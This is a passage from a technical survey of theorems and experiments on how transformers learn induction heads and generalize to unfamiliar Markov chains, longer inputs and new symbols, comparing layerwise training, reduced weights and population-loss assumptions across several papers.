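Huang and colleagues then use the doubling repeatedly. A model that solves problems of length 2ᵏ also solves problems of length 2ᵏ⁺¹, so it can label those longer problems and train on its own answers. They prove that after on the order of log d rounds, the model solves the longest problems the task allows, a length set by the number of available variables. Each round sharpens the attention on longer inputs, which removes the limit that dilution imposes.

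The attention layer in this result resembles the second layer of an induction head. It finds the relation that contains the variable in the latest answer. However, the match is unique, and the input format already binds the parts of each relation together, so the model doesn't need a layer that copies the previous token. The model also stores the actions in its feed-forward weights instead of estimating them from the sequence. If a test changed what an action does, the model would keep applying the old action at every length, whereas an induction head would read the new rule from the context.

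## What layerwise training, reduced weights and population loss contribute

Most of the training theorems simplify training in the same three ways. One group of weights is trained at a time, only a few weights are free, and training lowers the expected loss over the whole data distribution instead of the loss on a finite training set. The table compares the results. In the experiment in its last row, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained all the weights of a two-layer transformer together on a copying task.

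| Result | Weights trained | Order | Loss | New matrices | New dependency structure | Longer sequences | N-gram contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | Position scores A₁, token scores A₂ | A₁, then A₂ | Population | Proved above a floor | Can fail | Can fail | Built and tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Set weights, position weights, strength a | In that order | Population | Tested; can fail | Can fail | Tested up to 1,000 tokens | Proved for the selected lags |
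| *What One Cannot, Two Can* | Distance scores, attention strength | In that order | Population | Proved, after a repair | Can fail | Can fail | Built and tested |
| Kawata and colleagues | W_V, W_KQ | One step each | Population, finite sample | Not part of the task | Proved or fails, depending on R | Proved if R is low | Not addressed |
| Huang and colleagues | Feed-forward layer, attention | In that order | Population | Can fail (new actions) | Not addressed | Proved up to a limit | Not addressed |
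| Song and colleagues | All | Together | Fresh samples | Tested on new token frequencies | Not addressed | Tested on longer repeats | Not addressed |

"Can fail" means that an earlier section calculated a failing example that the theorem does not cover. "Built" means that the paper gives suitable weights but does not prove that training finds them. The table leaves out Bietti and colleagues and Edelman and colleagues, who analyse only the first few gradient steps and prove nothing about the four kinds of unfamiliar input.

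No row has a proof in all four columns on the right, and no proof covers a transformer with all its weights free.

### Training one layer at a time

In Nichani and colleagues' proof, layerwise training holds the second layer's strength at its tiny starting value, which keeps the first layer's gradient close to the score that ranks possible parents. If the strength grew at the same time, the gradient would also depend on the model's changing predictions, and the proof would have to track both layers at once.

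The theorem on new transition matrices starts from the final weights, so any training procedure that reached them would have the same guarantee. In the experiments, training all the weights of the full networks together still produced the same pattern. For a single parent, layerwise training therefore helps find the weights but adds nothing to the claim about unfamiliar inputs.

With several parents, the training schedule can change the result. Chen and colleagues say they use three stages to simplify the analysis, because they expect the separated growth rates to produce the same order when all weights train together.

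This argument compares how the three groups finish, but joint training also depends on how they start. While a is close to zero, the set weights change at a rate proportional to a/C, where C is the sum of their squares. By direct calculation, the strength a starts to grow at the rate Σ p_R Ĩ(R), the average score of the sets under their current shares, which depends on neither a nor the sequence length. Suppose a starts at the theorem's L^(−3/2) and C is of order one. The set weights would then need a time of order L^(3/2) log L, while a would reach order one in a time that doesn't grow with L, so the last group would move first. The staged simulation avoided this regime because C was 7 × 0.01² = 0.0007 and a started at 0.01, which makes the factor 4a/C about 57.

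Chen and colleagues also trained all the parameters jointly for 10,000 epochs, after adding trainable query, key and value matrices to the first layer so that its attention could depend on tokens as well as positions. By direct calculation, each head started with about 57% of its weight on its own lag, whereas the theorem requires at least 98.9%.

The model first favoured the wrong set, lags 2 and 3. Later it favoured the true parents, lags 1 and 2, and the loss dropped sharply. But the true parents' share of the set weights levelled off near 0.6, with two other sets near 0.2 each. In the staged theorem, the share of all other sets falls to 1/L. The query and key matrices stayed close to zero and the value matrix became a multiple of the identity, so the first layer still copied tokens by position. These results support the form of the reduced model more than the argument about separate stages.

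How much the missing 0.4 matters depends on which sets hold it. In the reduced model, a position's score is the total share of the sets on which it agrees with the current context. Suppose there are three tokens, all contexts are equally likely, and a = 5. By direct calculation, positions that don't match both parents get this much of the attention:

| Shares of the sets | Weight on non-matching positions |
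|---|---|
| {1, 2}: 1 | 0.05 |
| {1, 2}: 0.6, {1}: 0.2, {2}: 0.2 | 0.09 |
| {1, 2}: 0.6, {1, 3}: 0.2, {2, 3}: 0.2 | 0.14 |

As a grows, the highest score goes to positions that agree on every set with a positive share. In the bottom row, that means agreement at lags 1, 2 and 3. This head needs three times as much data, but it can also handle a chain whose parent has moved to lag 3, where the head in the top row gives a uniform forecast. The second layer of the full model, as printed, also compares the copied tokens directly, which adds to the score for a match at any single lag and would reduce the difference between the rows.

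Joint training could also bring back a parent that staged training drops. In the earlier ternary example, the first stage keeps lag 2 alone, but it compares the sets while a is near zero and the model forecasts overall token frequencies. The same gradient formula gives scores for larger a. Here they are for long sequences when {2} already holds nearly all the weight, calculated directly:

| Attention strength a | Score of {2} | Score of {1, 2} |
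|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.132 | 0.102 |
| 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.131 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.162 |

The order reverses at a ≈ 0.54. Once the forecast makes full use of lag 2, more weight on lag 2 no longer improves it, but positions that match both parents still do. If the set weights are still training at that point, {1, 2} starts to grow relative to {2}. When a is large, the forecast approaches the true probabilities before {1, 2} holds most of the weight. The gradient on the set weights then shrinks, which might be why the shares in the joint experiment stopped below 1.

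The staged schedule freezes the set weights before a gets that far, so it partly causes the failure on the sum rule, where the head with only lag 2 gives a uniform forecast. The calculation gives only the direction of the gradient and assumes that the heads already copy their lags exactly. It doesn't prove that joint training recovers the parent, and recovery could be slow if the weight of {1, 2} has become very small.

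### Which layer has to learn first

Bietti et al. and Kawata et al. train the output weights before the attention weights. Nichani et al. train the first attention layer first, but with the output matrix already set to its final value. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) proves that the order matters in a much simpler task, which needs no induction head.

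The model must decide whether a word contains a particular symbol s from an alphabet of d symbols. Nobody tells it which symbol, so it has to find s from labelled examples. The words have random lengths with no upper limit, and their average length of d − 1 makes half of them positive. A single attention head gives each symbol i a score αᵢ, and an output weight βᵢ turns the attention into an answer,

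f(w) = Σᵢ βᵢ γᵢ(w) − 1,

where γᵢ(w) is the share of the attention that goes to copies of symbol i. The ideal solution has β_s = 2, all other output weights at zero and a high score for s.

Training either layer alone fails for some choice of s, whatever values the other layer has. When d is at least 9, taking one gradient step on the attention scores from uniform attention and then fully training the output weights also fails for some s, whatever the step size and the starting output weights. The order that works is to take one step on the output weights, take one step on the attention scores, and then train the output weights until they converge.

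The gradient explains the difference. The effect of αᵢ on the answer is γᵢ(βᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼγⱼ). If all output weights are equal, this is zero, because it makes no difference which symbols get the attention. If the output weights instead start at zero and are updated first, then by direct calculation the first step raises β_s by 2(d − 1)/(d − 2) times as much as the other weights, or 2.25 times for ten symbols. The attention step then raises the score of s and lowers all the others. The models for Markov chains have the same dependence between layers.

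Han and Ghoshdastidar also tested the three-phase order numerically on other language recognition, regression and in-context learning tasks, and it beat the other layerwise schedules on most of them. They suggest it as a reasonable simplification of how transformers train, and it would be a less drastic one than a preset output matrix.

Training on words of unlimited length does not by itself give reliable answers on long words. The paper's construction reaches a loss of at most ε with a score of log(4d/ε²) for s and zero for the other symbols. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, one copy of s weighs as much as 4,000 other symbols. If a word contains s once among 5,000 symbols, the answer is −0.11, which has the wrong sign. The average training word has nine symbols, so words this long practically never occur in training and hardly affect the loss. As with the induction heads, attention that is sharp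 enough for the training distribution becomes diluted on much longer inputs.

### Weights with preset values

The reduced model cannot store training matrices, and much of its out-of-distribution guarantee depends on this limitation, as in the earlier example of a prior with only two matrices.

A full transformer could store a table of next-token probabilities in the block of the output matrix that reads the current token. The constant-mean condition makes such a table useless, because the best fixed row for each token is the average over the training prior, which is uniform. This may partly explain why the full attention-only networks of Nichani and colleagues ended up close to the reduced model, although most of their weights were free to do something else. The networks in which Park and colleagues found retrieval also had feed-forward layers, which can combine evidence about the transition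 matrix with the current token.

In real text, some words usually follow others whatever the context, so a stored table of next-word probabilities is useful. *How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang et al., 2024) builds this into its target, which combines a 4-gram model with an in-context 2-gram. The 4-gram model predicts from the last three tokens with fixed probabilities, and the in-context 2-gram is what an induction head computes. A two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers learns this target in four phases. It learns part of the 4-gram, makes little progress on the induction head for a while, acquires the induction head abruptly, and finally converges on both.

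Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the delay. Some parameters enter the attention layers' output at a higher order than others, so their gradients start out much smaller. The proportions of the two parts in the target also affect how fast the model learns each one. The order of learning agrees with experiments by Bietti and colleagues, in which the model learned fixed 2-gram statistics before it formed an induction head.

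On unfamiliar inputs, a model can have an induction head that doesn't determine its forecast. Suppose a stored table and the context each contribute half of the forecast. If the table gives a token probability 0.9 but a new chain produces it with probability 0.1, the forecast approaches 0.5 as the context grows, instead of the correct 0.1. A model whose training stops during the plateau would do worse, since it would have no induction head to respond to the new chain. The reduced models rule out both cases by design.

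Wang and colleagues' construction also addresses dilution in longer sequences. Its first layer uses ALiBi with a penalty of p for each further step back and does not let a position attend to itself, so the previous token has the highest score. Because the scores fall steadily with distance, the previous token's weight is at least 1 − e^(−p) at every length, or 0.993 for p = 5. They prove that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can approximate an induction head with an error of order e^(−p) that doesn't depend on sequence length. The induction head in this theorem has a fixed matching strength, so non-matching positions still get some weight. The theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist.

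Training can keep most weight directions unused even if nobody fixes them in advance. The 19-dimensional subspace in Muşat and colleagues' work results from training, whereas the restriction in the reduced model is an assumption.

Some papers also supply the copying layer ready-made. Kawata and colleagues put the previous token into the input, and Chen and colleagues start each head with most of its weight on the right lag. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) gives the copying layer explicit weights in a related task, where a transformer looks for a path through a directed graph by depth-first search, following edges to unvisited nodes and backtracking at dead ends. The prompt lists each edge as a source followed by a target, so to find where an edge from the current node leads, the model must match the node with a source and return the next token, much as an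 induction head does.

For dense graphs with N nodes, Ma and Sojoudi prove that a single attention layer needs a size of order N², where size is heads times width times bits of precision. Their proof adapts the communication argument of Sanford and colleagues. Two layers need only about N log N. The first layer copies the previous token's content to each position, and the construction still works if the copies shrink to three quarters of their original magnitude. The second layer can then compare the current node with the source of each edge and account for the nodes already visited.

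The paper's learning result is that a two-layer model trained by gradient flow on a specially designed curriculum generalizes to unseen graphs. Relabelling the nodes leaves the curriculum's distribution unchanged. This resembles the symmetry condition of Nichani and colleagues, under which training can't treat one token differently from another. Nothing in this training favors particular node names, so it is less surprising that the model can handle graphs with new arrangements of edges.

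Among the theorems in the table, only those of Nichani and colleagues and *What One Cannot, Two Can* have a first layer that starts out uniform and learns to copy the right token. Both concern a single parent. Nichani and colleagues also trained networks on data with two or three parents per token, with one first-layer head per parent. In the examples they show, each head learned a different parent without being assigned one. They leave the proof for multiple parents open because of the symmetry between heads. So the assignment that Chen and colleagues build into the starting weights is needed for their proof, but probably not for training in practice.

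### An expected loss in place of a training set

A finite training set limits both the number of transition matrices and the number of sequences, and the two limits have different effects.

With too few sequences, the gradient is noisy. The three-token example from the section on dependency structure gives a rough estimate of how many are enough. Up to a common factor, in the first gradient step on the first layer for a plain chain of 100 positions, the parent's entry exceeds any other entry in its row by at least about 0.056 on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.95 per sequence. There are 4,851 such comparisons, so if the errors are roughly normal, about 6,000 sequences make it 99% likely that the parent's entry is the largest in every row after that step. This direct calculation covers only one step and one easy prior, but it suggests that the population loss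 is a mild assumption for finding the parent.

Theorems with explicit sample sizes are rare. Kawata and colleagues prove one for their trigger task, though it requires far more sequences than their experiments use. Han and Ghoshdastidar show that their three-phase schedule needs on the order of d log d examples for any fixed tolerance. Neither result concerns Markov chains. The convergence theorems of Nichani and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *What One Cannot, Two Can* all use the population loss and give no sample sizes.

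A full network trained on too few matrices may memorize them, as Park and colleagues observed. The reduced model can't memorize them, but a random sample of matrices meets the constant-mean condition only approximately. A small sample can violate it badly enough that the first layer copies each position's own token instead of its parent's.

To see how likely this is, suppose there are two tokens, each repeat probability in each training matrix is uniform between 0 and 1, and each matrix contributes a very large number of long sequences. As before, λ is the sum of the two repeat probabilities minus 1. The score of the position itself is now the average of λ over the list, and the parent's score is the average of λ². The chance that the position itself scores higher is roughly:

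| Matrices in the training list | Chance that a position's own token beats the parent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 20 | 4% |
| 50 | 0.2% |

When that happens, the model fails on new matrices, as it did after training on the sticky chain. The population loss over the full prior removes this risk because λ averages to exactly zero.

However, even the prior with only a three-token matrix and its transpose has an exactly uniform average, so the number of matrices is not decisive. The reduced model mainly needs the right averages from the population loss.

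### Transformers with every weight free

Song and colleagues test a small attention-only transformer with two layers and one head per layer. They use standard components, including rotary position encoding, skip connections and the AdamW optimizer. They train all weights at once, with no preset blocks or layerwise schedule.

Each training sequence has 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 64, with frequencies that follow a power law, so a few tokens are much more common than the rest. A segment of 10 to 19 tokens occurs twice, with random tokens before, between and after the copies. Every training step uses newly generated sequences, which approximates training on the population loss. The measure of success is accuracy on the second copy. In the out-of-distribution test, all tokens are equally common and the repeated segment has 25 tokens.

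At first the model learned the token frequencies and predicted the most common token. Its error fell on the training distribution but not on the test distribution. Around step 2,000, both errors dropped abruptly. A one-layer transformer trained on the same data stayed in the first phase. This phase resembles the start of training in the reduced model, whose early predictions are also the overall token frequencies. In the Markov task, however, those frequencies differ from sequence to sequence.

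Song and colleagues then looked for the circuit in the weights. The first head's output matrix, W_OV, determines what the head writes at each position. The second head's matching matrix, W_QK, determines how it compares positions. The product W_QK W_OV therefore shows whether the second head matches what the first head writes, a role similar to that of A₂ in the reduced model. They measured several things during training:

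- How strongly the diagonal of the product stands out from its other entries. By direct calculation, an exact multiple of the identity in d dimensions scores √(d − 1) on their measure.
- Whether the main directions that the first head writes to are the main directions that the second head reads from. The score compares the ten leading directions of each matrix.
- How much attention the first head gives to the previous token, using random tokens so that only position can guide it.
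- For what share of the vocabulary a token matches itself best through the two layers, with position information removed.

The first two scores jumped at the same time as test accuracy. This alignment, called subspace matching, is a looser condition than a diagonal A₂, since the second score reaches its maximum when two subspaces share a single direction. But averaging over directions gave similar results. After training, the first head attended mainly to the previous token even in sequences of random tokens, and the second head matched tokens.

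The layers divide the work as they do in the reduced models, even though all weights were free to train. The first layer works by position and the second by token identity, so neither step depends on how common the tokens are. That explains why the circuit can survive a change in token frequencies. The timing differs from the layerwise proofs, where the first layer finishes training before the second begins to change. In the experiment, accuracy and alignment between the layers appeared together.

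The test is narrower than the one in the theorem of Nichani and colleagues. It measures copying, so it doesn't show whether the model would estimate the probabilities of an unfamiliar transition matrix. Song and colleagues describe the longer segment as length generalization, but the whole sequence stays at 64 tokens, so the test never reaches positions beyond those in training. A head that matches only the current token can't be perfect on this test. By direct calculation, in a segment of 25 uniformly drawn tokens with about ten random tokens before the second copy, the current token occurs elsewhere about 40% of the time, which leaves the head with several candidate successors.

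The same network can also memorize. In another experiment, Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool. As the pool shrank from 1,000 patterns to 750, the model needed more steps to learn the copying rule. Below 740 patterns, it did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps. With small pools, it still reached low error on the training distribution, but its attention patterns looked very different from those of a model that copies. The threshold is specific to this network and training time, but the result shows why the reduced weights matter. Two matrices are enough when the architecture allows only counting, whereas a network with free weights can fail to learn the rule from hundreds of patterns.

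The last part of the study covers large language models pretrained on ordinary text, where nobody chose the circuit. Song and colleagues ranked attention heads by how strongly they behaved like induction heads on repeated random tokens, then disabled the top ones. This made little difference on simple reasoning prompts with familiar names and labels. When they replaced the names or labels with arbitrary symbols, disabling the top heads reduced accuracy much more than disabling the same number of random heads.

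They also used arithmetic word problems with names and items replaced by strings of symbols. The table shows the share of correct answers from two 70-billion-parameter models:

| Model | No heads removed | 100 induction heads | 100 random heads | 200 induction heads | 200 random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.97 |

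Removing induction heads also hurt performance on the original problems, so the arithmetic results are not specific to unfamiliar inputs. Song and colleagues suggest that step-by-step solutions rely on copying intermediate results. They also suggest that the models answer familiar versions of the simple prompts from memorized facts and need induction heads when the symbols are new. If so, a large model contains both kinds of solution that appear separately in the reduced models, and the input determines which one it uses.

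The alignment between layers also appears in these models, but across many heads instead of two. Song and colleagues took the main directions that the induction heads read from, 50 in GPT-2 and a twentieth of the hidden dimension in the other models, and then edited a quarter of all attention heads. Copying accuracy fell slightly when the edited heads could use only these directions to compute attention, and sharply when they could use everything except these directions. Exchanging the matching matrices among the induction heads changed the predictions only a little, which suggests that the heads share a code for the copied token.

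These interventions identify what the trained models use, so they are evidence about step 2 of a guarantee, which concerns how known weights behave. They don't show why training produced those weights or which other data would have produced a different circuit.
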